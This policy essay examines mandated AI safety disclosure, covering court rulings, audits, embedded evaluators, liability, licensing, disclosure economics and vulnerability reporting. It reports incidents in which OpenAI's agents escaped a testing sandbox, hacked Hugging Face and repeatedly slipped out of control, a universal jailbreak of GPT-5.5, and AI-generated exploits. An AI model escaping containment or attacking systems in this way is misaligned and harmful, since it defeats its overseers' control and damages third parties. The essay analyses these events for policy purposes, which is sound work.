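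- Intermediate scrutiny, which lawyers call the *Central Hudson* test after a 1980 case, applies to commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case, is the easiest to pass. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", which need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

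Much depends on whether the court calls the disclosure commercial speech. Narrowly defined, this is speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. Courts often also include facts about a product that help people decide whether to buy it, but they disagree about how far the category extends.

The most useful precedent for opponents of reporting mandates is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state had required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories of content. It defended this as a transparency measure, but the judges found that the reports were not advertisements and would make companies reveal their opinions on contested political subjects. They compared the requirement to a law forcing a company to reveal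 its managers' political affiliations, which might interest customers but would not be commercial speech. They applied strict scrutiny and told the lower court to block those provisions.

The same court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. AEI quotes the judges as saying the law turned companies into "censors for the State". This requirement is closer to AI safety reporting, because the companies had to identify risks and say how they would reduce them.

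Later decisions have been more favorable to disclosure. In 2025 Oregon won an appeal over a law that makes drug manufacturers report prices and related information. According to the court's summary in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), economic facts about particular drugs on the market are commercial speech. On November 9, 2026, the same court issued a split ruling on California's climate disclosure laws, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Companies must still report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court accepted that giving investors information that companies have and investors lack is a substantial interest, which is similar to the first argument for AI disclosure. But it found that requiring companies to report emissions by suppliers and customers,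 or to predict how climate change would affect their business, was probably unconstitutional.

The AB 2013 case is the first of these disputes to concern AI. In the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal held that information about training data was probably commercial speech because it helps customers compare models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, of eventually winning. On appeal, the Knight Institute asked for a more relaxed test in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief. The judges who heard the appeal on November 18 seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026).

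Even if California wins, the legal status of SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and information about their risk assessments, would remain unsettled. Reporting the result of a test that a company has already run is similar to reporting its own emissions. Estimating whether its next model might help someone cause a catastrophe is more like forecasting climate risk, and a court could treat that estimate as compelled opinion. The state's case may be stronger because the estimate concerns the developer's own product. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie disclosures to products where they can, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of contested issues.

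Confidential reports to an agency may be legally safer. Part of the Appeal, a legal newsletter, read the Oregon decision to mean that the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to reporting to the government only when it requires a political or ideological statement. The climate ruling makes that reading doubtful, since the court also applied strict scrutiny to figures on other companies' emissions. A developer might challenge a duty to report how its customers misuse a model on the same grounds. A reporting duty is also harder to defend for models that a developer keeps for its own research, because no customer is choosing whether to buy them and a court therefore has less reason to treat facts about them as commercial speech.

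## The case for audits, liability or licensing instead of disclosure

Some critics think both camps are arguing about the wrong policy. A developer that writes a report about itself decides what to test, which results to include and how to describe them, and most readers cannot repeat the work. These critics would put more trust in an outsider who inspects the company, a court that makes it pay for harm, or an official who can block a model's release. Few of them want to abolish disclosure, but they doubt it does much on its own.

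Doubts about disclosure are older than frontier AI. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) questioned the assumption that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. They described ten limits to transparency. For example, a company can hide an important fact among thousands of trivial ones, and disclosure achieves little if its readers have no power to respond.

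The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that American lawmakers keep requiring disclosures, from loan terms to medical consent forms, that most people don't read or can't use. They were writing about ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, so their argument applies better to system cards than to confidential reports to officials. A trained official would understand more of a report than a customer would, but would still see only what the company had put in it.

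The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the problem of unchecked claims. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its external red-teaming had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word, and a longer system card would not have changed that.

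SB 53 punishes lying with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, the attorney general first has to find out that a statement is false, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue over noncompliance (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)).

### Independent audits

An auditor checks a company's claims against its records, its models and what its staff say. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to strengthen this kind of checking, the "verify" in "trust but verify".

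Auditors can see much more than the public. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it drew on five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. New York requires only one, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The Illinois auditor must have experience in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must judge whether the company substantially complies with the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

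Lawyers disagree about how much of the audit Illinois officials will see. In the National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes a redacted report that goes to both the public and the state, while *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state receives the full version. If the first account is right, officials will know no more about the audit than the public does.

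TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is fair when auditors must judge whether a model is safe, because experts don't agree on how to measure that. It is weaker when auditors check whether a company ran the tests it committed to in its own safety framework.

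California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Under two laws signed in September 2026, auditors must register with the state. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because it feared fragmented standards, while OpenAI supported them (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

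### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers began admitting outside evaluators before any law required it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic gave METR such access in October and compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations and linked the agreements to its commitments under the September 2026 White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

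The terms differ a great deal. The Anthropic terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the OpenAI terms come mostly from the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public |
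| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff, for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of models from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
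| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of whether its models are aligned, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what Altman promised. At OpenAI, no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;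 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that colleagues turned off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show it. If they don't and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

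These organizations also worked with OpenAI to choose what to assess. Thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the purpose of the Illinois audits.

Evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access, which may affect what they write. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by October 8. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

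METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, provided the best evidence when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first allowed two days on site, then extended access to six days over three visits. The investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

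That admission is evidence of their honesty, but it also shows why Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is too generous. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can publish a harsh report on Anthropic, but it has no legal right to return next year.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce this dependence by having the government license the organizations that assess developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea, wants verifiers to compete on their methods and to lose their licenses if their work fails in practice. But competition could also reward lenient verifiers if developers choose among them, and the government might not notice until a model had caused harm. The source of funding also matters. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House was considering either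 a regulator funded by the companies it would oversee or a voluntary ratings scheme like the one for movies.

### Liability

Supporters of liability would let each company choose its own precautions and make it pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 4%. It prevents $3 million of expected harm (6% of $50 million), so a company that expects to pay for accidents will buy it. No official has to know that the safeguard exists, and the company can replace it as soon as a better one appears, without waiting for an outdated rule to be changed.

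But if victims can prove who harmed them in only one case out of three, the company expects the safeguard to save it $1 million and won't buy it. A company buys a safeguard when the expected harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance of having to pay, is greater than the cost. Secrecy lowers the chance of having to pay. Damages also do little to deter a company too small to pay them.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is the clearest test of liability so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it misled the public about its safety and that its testing was a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes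 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

The nuisance claim is partly about future risk, so liability claims can sometimes be brought before an injury. Still, Bonta sued four months after the attack, and he depended on OpenAI for much of what he knew. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the company gave Bonta's office. But he argues that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent.

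The civil penalties would be small if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, which would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, and the claim on profits could cost OpenAI far more. When a company can't predict a penalty, it can't compare that penalty with the cost of a safeguard.

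One of California's new laws ties liability to audits. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for audits that the state doesn't require, but also a reason to look for easy ones, so the rules on auditors' independence matter even though the audits are voluntary.

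### Licensing

Under licensing, a developer has to show officials that a model is safe enough before releasing it. Officials could stop the release after a bad finding, which the Commerce rule would not have let them do. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer concluded from the GPT-5.5 release that no frontier developer "should be the one who gets to decide". In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

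The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers instead of the models, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development only if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Fathom wants Congress to add milder powers that officials could use earlier. In mid-September the bill was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

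The objection that rules delay useful technology is much stronger against licensing than against reporting, because a developer would have to wait for a decision. Officials would also have a lot of discretion, since two competent officials could disagree about whether the same red-team results show "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", the bill's standard for companies and verifiers. An administration could be slow to approve models from a company it disliked, or quick to approve a friend's. Dean Ball's doubts about federal expertise also matter more for licensing, because an agency that doesn't understand an application may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

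A license for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during testing. To cover such cases, lawmakers would have to require approval for training or internal use, and officials would then be supervising everyday research.

### The information all three depend on

A licensing office would start with an application written by the developer, who would again choose which tests to describe unless officials could demand the underlying records or run their own tests. Courts can compel a company to produce documents, and Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, but someone has to know enough to begin a case. Evaluators without a legal right of access see only what the company agrees to show them. So each alternative needs some form of mandated access, though the information can stay confidential.

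The critics are right that a report nobody can check is weak evidence, but that is a reason to add inspection to a reporting mandate, as Illinois has done. Legislators would have to specify what access inspectors get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without defining the term, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. METR has proposed terms that a statute could adopt, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

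## Would developers test and disclose without being required?

A reporting mandate would be pointless if developers voluntarily tested their models and published the results. Economists have an old argument that companies in a competitive market will come close to doing this, because buyers will take silence as a bad sign.

### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the argument in separate papers in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. Suppose each firm knows the quality of its own product and can prove it, while buyers know only that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the market. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, so if every firm keeps quiet, each gets the average, 0.5. Firms above 0.5 would earn more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 0.5 and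 will pay them only 0.25. That gives the firms between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to disclose, and this repeats until only the worst firm has nothing to gain. Buyers end up knowing every firm's quality without a law requiring disclosure.

Proof usually costs something, which stops the process early. Call the cost c, and suppose that firms below some quality t stay silent. Buyers pay the silent firms their average quality, t/2. A firm exactly at t would earn t − c by disclosing and t/2 by keeping quiet, and at the cutoff these are equal:

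t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If proving quality costs c, firms with quality above 2c disclose and the others don't. When c is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.2 and the worst fifth of firms stay silent. Forcing them to disclose would be wasteful, since each would spend 0.1 to prove a quality that averages 0.1.

AI buyers pay for quality that they will experience themselves, so they don't reward careful developers for publishing safety tests or desert a developer that publishes nothing. If they did, opponents of mandates would be right. A company that buys a programming assistant cares whether the code works, and it has little reason to pay extra because the same model refuses to help a stranger make a virus. The harm from such a virus is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Two models that write equally good code will sell for about the same price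 even if one is far easier to misuse. The safer developer gains nothing from buyers by proving that its model is safer, so even a small disadvantage to disclosing is enough to stop it.

The argument holds up better when customers themselves are at risk. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child care how it responds to talk of suicide, and a developer with a good record might well advertise it. But parents would need to trust the evidence, and a weak test of a dangerous model can look as reassuring as a good test of a safe one to a reader who sees only the result.

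Comparing developers is also hard. In September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models within a week, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to clarify the differences between frontier models. They noted that labs often test different things. Even when two labs report the same benchmark (a standard test), they may have used different versions, tools or settings. Buyers who can't rank what developers disclose will struggle to infer anything from what they leave out.

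### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Unraveling also assumes that every firm already knows how good its product is. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) dropped that assumption in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a firm must pay to learn how dangerous its product is. Testing costs some firms less than others, and buyers can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested.

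Suppose a product is worth 10 to a buyer if it is safe. It is equally likely to cause no harm or harm worth 8, which the buyer bears. A test that reveals whether it is harmful costs 1.

Suppose the law makes firms disclose any result they have. If a firm doesn't test, buyers correctly conclude that it doesn't know, expect harm of 4 and pay 6. If it does test, it can charge 10 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 6, or 5 after the cost of the test. The firm earns more by not testing, so the duty to disclose produces no information.

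Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. A firm with a good result announces it and charges 10, while a firm with a bad result says nothing, so buyers can't tell it from the firms that never tested. Imagine 100 firms, of which 50 can test for 1 and 50 would have to pay 5, too much to be worthwhile. The first 50 test, and on average 25 of them get good results and announce them. The 75 silent firms are the 50 that never tested, whose products do an average harm of 4, and the 25 that know their product does harm of 8. The average harm among them is (50 × 4 + 25 × 8) ÷ 75, or about 5.33, so buyers pay 4.67 for a silent firm's product.

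A firm that can test cheaply now expects to earn about 6.33 if it tests (half of 10 plus half of 4.67, minus 1) and 4.67 if it doesn't. Testing pays because the firm can hide a bad result, and also because buyers have become suspicious of firms that disclose nothing. Buyers learn about 25 safe products they would not have known about under the mandate, but those who buy from the 25 firms with bad results pay 4.67 for something worth 2.

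Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, and they found no simple condition that determines which is better. They proved that mandates can backfire but did not predict that they will. Still, their result shows lawmakers that a duty to report is risky without a duty to test. The 2023 order and the Commerce rule had this weakness, since they asked for the results of red-team tests that developers had conducted but did not require developers to test.

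If a government could control exactly how much firms test, the problem would disappear, and the law should require disclosure. But regulators rarely know enough to do that. Polinsky and Shavell note that bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test against a flame for 30 minutes but not longer, and they don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic. A law on AI testing would have similar gaps. It could require red-teaming for help with biological weapons but leave out a danger its drafters had not thought of.

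#### How far this applies to AI

The model leaves out the most obvious reason to test, that a firm can repair what it finds. Suppose a firm can remove the harm for 2. Even under a duty to disclose, it can test, make the repair if necessary and always charge 10. After paying 1 for the test and an average of 1 for repairs, since it has an even chance of needing one, it expects to earn 8, against 6 without testing. So a disclosure mandate shouldn't put developers off looking for flaws they know how to fix. It is more likely to put them off looking for dangers that nobody can easily remove, such as hacking skill that comes with being good at programming.

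These calculations assume that buyers care about the harm. If the harm falls on strangers, buyers pay 10 for the product whether or not it is dangerous. A firm earns 10 if it doesn't test and 8 if it tests and repairs, so customers give it no reason to test under either rule. A developer may still test because its staff care about safety or because an accident would damage its reputation, but a mandate that exposes bad results to critics and courts makes testing less attractive.

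Liability can change this. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was. If that includes harm to people who aren't customers, a firm that doesn't test expects to earn 10 minus 4, or 6, while one that tests and repairs still earns 8. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure work equally well under strict liability, because buyers know they will receive compensation and don't worry about the risk. The usual results hold under a negligence rule, because a firm that took proper care doesn't have to pay. AI developers pay for far less than all the harm their models do, because victims often can't prove who caused it.

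How much a disclosure mandate discourages testing also depends on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has some chance of finding out what a firm knows, for example through subpoenas or testimony under oath. If a developer could hide a bad result without being caught, a mandate would neither discourage it from testing nor make it disclose unfavorable results. Protecting whistleblowers therefore makes a disclosure law more effective but, without a duty to test, also gives developers more reason not to test.

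### What companies have published

Theory does not settle the question, so the companies' record matters. Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American law required frontier developers to publish their safety tests. Several groups have scored what companies did before then.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies publish about their main models, from the training data to the effects on society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the documents in which developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks.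 The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked a panel of experts to grade the companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is broader and more subjective.

| Scored by | What they scored | How | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, in 2025 | 100 indicators of what a company discloses | Average 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
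| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, on public evidence up to the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the promises | Average 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Apple 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Median 18%. Anthropic got 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies, on evidence up to June 3, 2026 | 37 indicators in six areas, graded by seven reviewers | Anthropic got C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

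If unraveling were happening, the most open companies would win customers and the rest would have to follow. The transparency index shows little sign of this among the largest developers, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have no incentive to earn a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers are closer to the buyers in the theory, perhaps because they can ask detailed questions and will face the consequences if, for example, a model's training data leads to a lawsuit.

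The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40. Trump's decision to end the federal reporting duty is a weak explanation for the fall, because that duty never required companies to publish anything and the largest drop, 37 points, was at Mistral, a French company. Wan and colleagues had also rewritten the indicators, which makes the totals hard to compare, as Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicized the results, also warned. Some of the earlier rise came from a change of method too, because in 2024 companies could earn points by submitting reports that contained unpublished information.

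Part of the fall was real, however. Companies that disclose voluntarily can stop at any time. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training in 2024, but not in 2025. Of the six companies that Wan and colleagues have tracked since 2023, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

Most companies publish results of safety tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these subjects.

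The promises companies made to the White House are more relevant to the purpose of the federal duty. All 16 companies published information about what their models can do, which also helps them market those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Voluntary evidence was therefore thinnest on two things the 2023 order had tried to obtain, information for officials and an account of how developers guard their models.

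A zero in this study means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. A company that answered the Commerce Department's confidential survey in 2024 would have earned no credit unless it had said so publicly. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

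The promises may not have changed companies' behavior much. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to what they promised. If so, the high scores partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway. This is some evidence that developers would disclose voluntarily, but only those already inclined to.

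The grades in the Future of Life Institute's scorecard support a similar reading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their highest grade for sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for the other two. The remaining six companies got a D+ or lower. The panelists' individual grades are confidential, so nobody can check how much they disagreed, and some panelists campaign for AI regulation. But the gap between the leaders and the rest is wide enough that a slightly more lenient panel would probably have found it too.

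### Promises to test

Safety frameworks are the closest thing to a voluntary duty to test. In them, developers say which dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if a model has them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies keep discretion over important decisions, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified.

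Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in an industry without decades of practice in managing risk. They also scored what companies wrote, and a company may test more or less than it promises. A framework that combined the best practice found among the 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median. Most developers therefore fall well short of commitments that at least one competitor has already made, which makes it hard to argue that stronger commitments are impractical.

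Vague wording lets a developer dispute what it promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

Companies can also rewrite their promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions of the frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the binding text. Eight of the revisions came with a published explanation, and Zhu checked whether it would inform a reader of each change. The explanations gave no hint of 30% of the changes and mentioned only the general subject of another 34%.

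Companies were less open about changes that weakened their promises. They did not identify 70% of these changes in their explanations, compared with 52% of those that strengthened promises. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research "substantially (e.g. 2x)" over the 2020–2024 rate. The revised version dropped the figure, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this pattern when firms can choose what to reveal, although Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write the explanations may simply be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

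Zhu was the only person to code the changes, with help from AI models that also did the reliability checks. The models often disagreed about whether an explanation fully identified a change or only hinted at it, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%. Counting by section instead of by individual commitment lowers the combined figure to 49%. The eight revisions also leave out the best practice. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions. It did not do this for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 changes were unidentified or only partly identified.

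Developers have also weakened their commitments to act on test results. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. A developer that will no longer pause unilaterally has less use for test results showing that it should.

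### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". About two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not yet published a system card for the model, although it had promised to publish safety reports, first to the White House in 2023 and again at an international summit in 2024.

A less clear case followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for harder problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The newsletter Model Republic asked whether Google had published any, and reported the reply in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.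 A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google's further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

If that is right, Google tested the model though no law required it to. The two replies also show that outsiders could not have known from Google's silence whether it had found a problem, run no new tests, or run them and seen no need to publish. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this uncertainty lets firms with bad results pass as firms that ran no tests.

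In September 2026, Campsie and colleagues wrote that most models come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations and system cards. But SB 53 was already in force, so the improvement is weak evidence of what developers would do voluntarily.

### What would settle the question

Nearly all of this evidence concerns publication. It shows that some leading developers publish a good deal voluntarily, others publish very little, and companies are more open about good news. It is much less informative about testing, because a test that a company never ran leaves no public record.

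To find out whether a duty to disclose deters testing, researchers would have to count the tests developers run, including unpublished ones, before and after the duty begins. A developer could report the number of tests, the subjects they covered and the staff time spent on them without revealing any results. Evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic could check the figures. If testing fell for the dangers the law covered and held steady for others, the effect Polinsky and Shavell describe would be the most likely explanation. Comparing companies on either side of a legal threshold would be harder because there are so few frontier developers.

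Researchers would need a different test for unraveling, one that measures whether customers reward openness about risks to other people. They could show business buyers otherwise identical offers, some with independently checked evidence that the model is hard to misuse, and see whether buyers would pay more for those. If they would not, competition can't be expected to produce that evidence, even if it produces good evidence about product features that customers use themselves.

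## Does reporting vulnerabilities help defenders or attackers?

A law that made developers disclose more would also make them disclose vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone make a system do what its makers meant to prevent. A good description of a vulnerability helps developers fix it, but it can also help attackers exploit it. Security researchers have argued for decades about how to inform defenders without helping attackers, and they have collected some evidence, almost all of it about ordinary software, whose flaws are usually easier to fix than those of AI models.

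### Flaws that AI finds and flaws in AI

AI systems have become very good at finding mistakes in ordinary programs. In October 2026 the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed a serious flaw that an Anthropic employee had reported. Anthropic said its Claude model had written a working attack that used the flaw. The flaw dated from a version released in 2016, and the fix changed four lines, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). On October 31, about two weeks after the fix, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute popular versions of Linux, still listed those versions as vulnerable. By then anyone could read the fix and work out what the flaw was. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw strangers apparently searching for them, although Hackaday knew of no mass attack.

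Finding such flaws is now cheap. That month, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux, found 2,300 possible flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them. The model produced 948 working attacks that turn limited access to a computer into full control, for about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 each. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has paid $20,000 for one such attack. Some AI companies have delayed the wide release of their strongest models so that selected partners could repair their own systems first, according to Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

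Jailbreaks are flaws in the models themselves, and they are harder to repair than software flaws. A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines and rewrite them, but a model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, and no single one is the mistake. The developer can train the model to refuse the requests in a report, or add a filter that blocks them, but a slightly different request may still work. A stricter filter also blocks people with good reasons to ask, such as biology students and security staff. The developer may not know whether its repair has worked, and outsiders may be unable to check, as with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

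One attack technique may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such weaknesses universal flaws. Similarly, thousands of ordinary software products may contain the same faulty component, but they can share the repair, whereas each AI developer has to retrain or filter its own model.

### Who learns of a flaw, when, and in how much detail

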